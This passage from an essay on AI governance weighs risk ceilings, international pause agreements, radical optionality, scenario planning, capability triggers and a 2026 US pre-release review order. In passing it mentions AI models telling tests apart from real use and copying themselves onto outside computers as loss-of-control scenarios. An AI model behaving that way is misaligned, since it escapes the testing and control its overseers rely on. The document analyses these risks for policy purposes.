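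Such companies might welcome a limit that applied to all of them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, ways for companies to commit themselves and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances. Giving every company more resources always brings the AI sooner, but whether it makes the AI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A regulator that limited computing power without knowing which was the case could therefore make the resulting AI more dangerous.

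### Competing countries and mutual pauses

A national ceiling does not bind foreign developers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the second country needs 12 months to catch up, because its progress slows as it has less left to copy.

If the second country keeps racing, a risk ceiling in the leading country lowers that country's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the chance for the world overall, because the ceiling slows the leader late, when the follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. A long delay on using new models for research has the same problem. Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety avoid this problem because they spread the delay more evenly.

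A mutual pause would avoid this problem if each country could tell whether the other was cheating. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train AI only in audited facilities. Each country could then respond if it caught the other advancing in secret. Gan finds that an agreement can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Even then, both countries might race because they don't trust each other.

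The agreement gets harder to sustain over time because chips keep accumulating during the pause. A country that cheats later has more computing power and can reach the frozen frontier faster. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. The other country then has less time to react, so it needs more intensive monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

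| Terms of the mutual pause | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Basic example, but monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Basic example, but monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

These dates depend on invented values for what each country wants and what monitoring costs. Gan also leaves out a serious drawback of inspections, which can threaten a country's security by revealing its secrets. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates, and it suggests that long pauses would be hard to sustain. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan includes a five-year pause, nearly twice the longest time in the table. To last that long, the agreement would probably have to limit chip production as well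 as chip use.

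## Building the capacity to act later

Risk ceilings, inspections and mutual pauses all need officials who can tell how dangerous an AI system is and who have the legal power to respond. A government that waits for obvious danger before hiring them will probably be too late. Governments can build this capacity now, before deciding how strictly to regulate AI.

### The evidence dilemma

The argument for building the capacity to act later starts from what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI is improving quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. An earlier edition, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), warned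 that waiting could even "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt suddenly.

Either mistake could be irreversible. Better tests would ease the dilemma, but Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Evidence of dangerous capabilities could therefore stay poor even after models have them.

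### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and put enormous effort into becoming able to regulate well later. This keeps options open, which has a value of its own when people expect to learn more. Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
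- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to govern it.
- Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology that matters so much to national security.
- Building the institutions to do this takes years, so governments can't wait until transformative AI exists.

A preview version of Winter and Bullock's essay lists five assumptions, including that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The full essay, dated 20 April 2026, omits this one, so people who expect AI to do more harm than good can also accept its premises.

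Winter and Bullock don't think governments can leave AI to the market. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, even if libertarians are right that excessive regulation held back nuclear power. If AI becomes as important to armies as nuclear weapons are, governments will eventually intervene, and unprepared ones may impose harsh or incompetent rules. AI companies therefore also have an interest in a capable regulator.

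Winter and Bullock repeat the familiar objections to strict precaution, that regulation can do harm and that AI might prevent a catastrophe. They add that research would continue in authoritarian countries, that governments predict technology badly, and that rules are hard to change. For example, the United States passed a law on home taping in 1992, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost immediately. Instead of precaution, they prefer a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run.

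That rule of thumb is poor evidence about extinction, because a technology that destroyed civilisation would leave nobody to record the exception. A better argument against detailed early rules is that prediction is difficult, but this difficulty also makes it hard to be confident that there is still time to prepare.

Most of the measures would give governments better information. Companies would publish their safety policies and confidentially report sensitive information, such as internal test results. Auditors would check whether the policies were adequate and whether companies followed them. Employees could warn a federal agency about serious dangers without risking their jobs, even if their employer had broken no law. California's recent AI law gives special protection only to employees who assess, manage or address catastrophic risks.

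Governments would also test advanced models themselves and support independent testers. They would help companies protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a government can't control how a model is used once a foreign power has stolen it. Governments would hire more experts than current rules require, and perhaps keep a reserve of people from industry who could help in an emergency.

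Finally, Winter and Bullock want regulators to define which models a law covers, because regulators can update a definition faster than a legislature can. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

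### Whether preparation is cheap

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would have a "negligible impact on innovation" and would mainly cost taxpayers money. Their claim is most convincing for confidential reporting. A rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes, but no AI company covered by the rule objected to the basic idea.

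Other measures have greater drawbacks. Winter and Bullock accept that publishing sensitive information can hurt companies, that audits are a heavier burden than reports, and that badly drafted whistleblower protections could help employees leave with trade secrets. Security strong enough to stop foreign spies would probably slow research by limiting who could see the code and the weights. Winter and Bullock propose voluntary standards, but companies that met them would still face this slowdown. Testing can also delay a release, and losing a month matters when the leading developer is only a few months ahead, unless its competitors face the same delay.

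Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, set out stricter tests for preparatory measures. A measure should target only development that could do serious and irreversible harm, and should barely slow the spread of existing AI. It should be cheap, or clearly useful, even if the feared risks never appear. It should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. The 23 measures they think pass these tests include more transparency, but companies would have to publish only information on matters such as how they manage risk, not technical information about AI progress.

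The public spending is easy to justify. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI, the government's testing body, at least $84 million a year. Jones uses a value of $10 million per life, which makes the lives of 340 million Americans worth $3,400 trillion. A year's budget is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by one in 40 million. If there is a 95% chance that the money achieves nothing, it has to reduce the risk by one in two million in the other 5% of cases to be worthwhile.

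Winter and Bullock go much further, arguing that governments should be willing to spend an "almost unlimited" amount. They reason that even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost, but whether it would depends on the size of the effect. Spending nothing on safety was the best choice in a third of Jones's simulations.

The most serious drawback of radical optionality is that companies keep building AI while the government prepares. If a dangerous system arrives before anyone uses the new capacity, civilisation is no better off than if the government had done nothing.

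### Testing policies against many futures

A government can choose what to prepare for with a method called decision making under deep uncertainty. Its users list many possible futures without asking which is most likely. They test each policy against these futures to find where it fails, and prefer one that does tolerably well in most of them. They also choose signposts, observable events that signal when to change policy. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says that this style of planning has shaped American defence and Dutch flood protection.

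Suppose a government is planning AI policy for the next ten years and can't answer three questions. Is the AI controllable? Will it advance slowly enough for the legislature to respond after a warning? Will there be an engineered pandemic that would end civilisation unless stopped? The answers combine into eight possible futures. Assume for now that there will always be a warning if the AI is uncontrollable, and that a controllable AI will be ready to stop the pandemic only if it advances quickly.

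| Policy | Futures in which civilisation survives | Where the policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 3 of 8 | All futures with uncontrollable AI, and a pandemic that controllable AI comes too late to stop |
| Ban AI for ten years | 4 of 8 | Every pandemic |
| Proceed until a warning, then let the legislature decide | 4 of 8 | Uncontrollable AI that advances quickly, and every pandemic that AI doesn't stop |
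| Proceed until a warning, then halt automatically | 5 of 8 | Every pandemic that AI doesn't stop |
| Automatic halt and strong pandemic defences | 8 of 8 | None |
| Ban and strong pandemic defences | 8 of 8 | None |

Officials can use the failures they find to improve the policies. An automatic halt protects against an AI that advances faster than the legislature can respond, and better vaccines and disease monitoring protect against the pandemic whatever happens with AI. Civilisation survives in every future under the last two policies, but a ban gives up ten years of benefits in the four futures where AI is controllable, so the automatic halt with pandemic defences looks best.

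A fourth question is whether an uncontrollable AI gives any warning. Adding it splits the four futures with uncontrollable AI into eight, making 12 in total. The automatic halt fails in the four without a warning, while the ban with pandemic defences works in all 12. The extra question therefore changes which policy is safest. An official deciding whether the ban is worth its drawbacks still needs some idea of how likely a danger without warning is. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their own work, that planners who don't assign weights to the scenarios still weight them implicitly by choosing which to include.

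Signposts for the halt could include a model copying itself to outside computers, or a company losing the ability to switch off its systems. Other signposts should let officials relax the rules, for instance when independent testers repeatedly fail to defeat a new method of controlling AI. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, also recommends reviewing controls on a fixed schedule, such as every three or six months. This would help if something important happened that nobody had chosen as a signpost.

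### Preparing abilities instead of predicting threats

Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the ones at the top, a method Mengesha and colleagues call "predict-then-act". Between 2008 and 2020, an influenza pandemic was ranked first on Britain's risk register, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, and they worked badly against Covid-19. Britain's national security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

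Under the alternative, "monitor-and-adapt", officials ask what abilities the government would need in many different crises, and keep checking which kind of crisis is developing. If an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers, for example, somebody would have to notice, an agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need the legal power to make the cloud company shut the computers down. Officials can check now whether the government could do all this, without estimating how likely such an escape is.

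Mengesha and colleagues applied the approach to scenarios involving loss of control, concentrated power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. They judged whether each government capability would help, whether officials could use it without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated its effectiveness and side effects. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highly under most of the decision rules they tried. If that result holds up, a government could start with these two capabilities before deciding how cautious to be.

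The least encouraging result was that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each of the 12 ready, it would have only a 28% chance of having them all. But in this small pilot, the team rated only 13 of its 65 listed capabilities, each at most twice, so the results illustrate the method and are not a reliable guide to spending.

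### Deciding in advance when to act

Capacity helps only if someone uses it in time. Mengesha and colleagues admit that their method doesn't set triggers. Winter and Bullock can't promise that everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. A reader commenting on a shorter article by Bullock (2026) wrote that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option. A government could have excellent testers and still spend the crucial months arguing about what the test results meant.

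With an if-then commitment, a company or government settles part of this argument beforehand by agreeing what measure will follow if a model reaches a specified capability. For example, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, then its developer will not release it without stronger safeguards. Nobody has to predict when the model will reach that point. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that several developers' frameworks include such commitments.

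Voluntary commitments are weak, however. According to Mengesha and colleagues, companies use different thresholds, outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one, and Anthropic now makes any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking verifiable measures. Bengio and colleagues find that when a developer decides the remaining risk is acceptable, there is no established way to check that decision before the model is released. A law could specify the test, who runs it and what happens if a model fails. It could also make the response automatic unless the legislature votes to cancel it, so a deadlock would not leave a dangerous model running.

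The trigger also has to come early enough. If a capability doubles every *m* months and the government needs *T* months to respond, it must set the trigger no higher than

2^(−*T*/*m*)

of the dangerous level. Fist and colleagues put the doubling time at seven months for AI's software skills and five months for its cybersecurity skills. The table gives the highest safe trigger at those speeds, as a share of the dangerous level.

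| Time the government needs to respond | Capability doubles every 7 months | Capability doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 87% |
| 1 year | 30% | 19% |
| 3 years | 3% | 0.7% |

The strongest argument for building capacity early is that a government that can respond quickly can wait longer before restricting AI. A government that can respond within a month can let AI advance almost to the dangerous level. One that would need three years to hire staff and pass laws has to act when AI is only a few per cent of the way there, before most voters see any danger. Companies that dislike premature restrictions therefore have a good reason to support a well-staffed regulator.

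The calculation assumes that officials know what level of capability is dangerous, which they don't, and that progress is steady. If AI speeds up its own development, the doubling time shrinks and the trigger has to be lower. Any trigger based on measured capability would fail if AI jumped suddenly from harmless to dangerous.

Some preparations also take years of technical work. Fist and colleagues note that, by some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world are working on ways to verify how AI chips are being used. Without this technology, countries that wanted to limit only the most dangerous AI research might have to stop all AI research, because they couldn't tell from outside which kind was being done.

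### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable for policy, and want to prepare society as a whole to cope with AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, recommends that governments reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. They expand on this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which compares resilience with nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands.

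They argue that nonproliferation is fragile because it depends on a single barrier. Inspectors can limit nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent material, and the main techniques are widely known. Models that anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. To maintain the barrier, governments would need ever more control over what people publish and release, and one advance that made training much cheaper could still break it.

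Narayanan and Kapoor accept some restrictions, but they ask for a stronger justification when a restriction responds to harm that has not yet happened, burdens people not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. A ban on releasing models, imposed by emergency order to stop possible terrorist attacks, would do all three.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is computer security. When worms began spreading across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies improved their browsers and operating systems, paid people to report flaws, and installed fixes faster. Automated tools that found flaws far better than any unaided human were freely available, and defenders used them too. The transition was still painful, and they expect hospitals, schools and power grids to be at real risk from AI. To guard against biological attacks, they recommend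 tracking access to dangerous materials and, like Leigh, screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The 2025 essay rejected scenarios in which AI suddenly accelerates. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research and want to measure it. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast society is transformed. They call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Such tests are a useful but incomplete measure of progress towards automating AI research, because AI can speed up a laboratory's work without writing a good paper on its own, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests.

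Resilience works very well against misuse and other existential risks, because a hospital that can handle one engineered disease is better prepared for another, whatever its origin. It also suits the gradual damage that Kasirzadeh describes. It works much less well against an AI that escapes human control and can attack many defences at once, and nobody can recover from extinction. A delay of a few months could be valuable against that danger if researchers used it to make the AI safer, even if it did little to stop terrorists from eventually getting similar models.

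Narayanan and Kapoor concede that resilience also requires new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American federal government is not good at this. They think politicians find restrictions tempting partly because a president can impose them alone.

### Power that governments could misuse

A government that can stop a dangerous AI can also use that power against its opponents. Winter and Bullock accept that regulators who are given new powers may use them too readily. They answer that elected politicians should oversee the regulators, and that reporting rules, safety tests and expert staff are hard to turn against citizens. They also argue that an unprepared government is more likely to respond to a crisis with something drastic and undemocratic, such as taking over AI development in a secret military project.

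For the same reason, the paper does not recommend broader emergency powers. Its example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which the government appeared to be punishing the company for lawful positions it had taken in a contract negotiation. Yet in a real emergency the government might need the same powers, such as the power to force a company to change a model. The paper suggests allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

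These safeguards are sensible, but they leave a gap. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, the capabilities needed only in the worst scenarios were all forms of containment, such as cutting off computing power or stopping a model's use. Radical optionality therefore guards against abuse by leaving out many of the powers that governments would need most if an AI escaped. A legislature could narrow the gap by authorising a few specific actions in advance, each with a defined trigger, an expiry date and quick review by a court.

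Oversight may also be weaker than Winter and Bullock hope. Another reader of Bullock's article pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026 that lets the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader argued that this makes it very hard to build the expert staff that radical optionality depends on.

### The American framework for access before release

The United States began a real test of these ideas in June 2026 with an executive order that asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before releasing them (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The arrangement was voluntary, focused on the models most capable of cyberattacks, and gave the government no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window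 for Frontier Models*, 2026).

As written, the order is close to what Winter and Bullock recommend. It gives officials information and practice in testing, with a modest burden on companies. When such an order was still a rumour, Narayanan and Kapoor considered it a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities.

In practice, the government has been stricter. An export-control directive in June forced Anthropic to withdraw two models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) regards the result as licensing in all but name.

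The rules are also secret. According to CBS News, the administration finished the detailed framework in August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026) but had still not published it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner wrote that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. Some details of security tests should stay confidential because they could help attackers. But if the thresholds are secret too, neither Congress nor the public can tell whether officials are applying them consistently or favouring particular companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for relying on verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

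These events support the fear that a government will turn voluntary cooperation into control. They also support Winter and Bullock's warning about unprepared governments, because officials had no law designed for dangerous AI and used an export law instead. A published law with clear triggers and a right of appeal would address both concerns better than the present arrangement.

The framework also offers little protection against loss of control. A review before public release may come too late if the developer has already used the model internally for months. And if testers found on the 29th day that a model could escape its developer's control, they would have no power under the order to stop its release.
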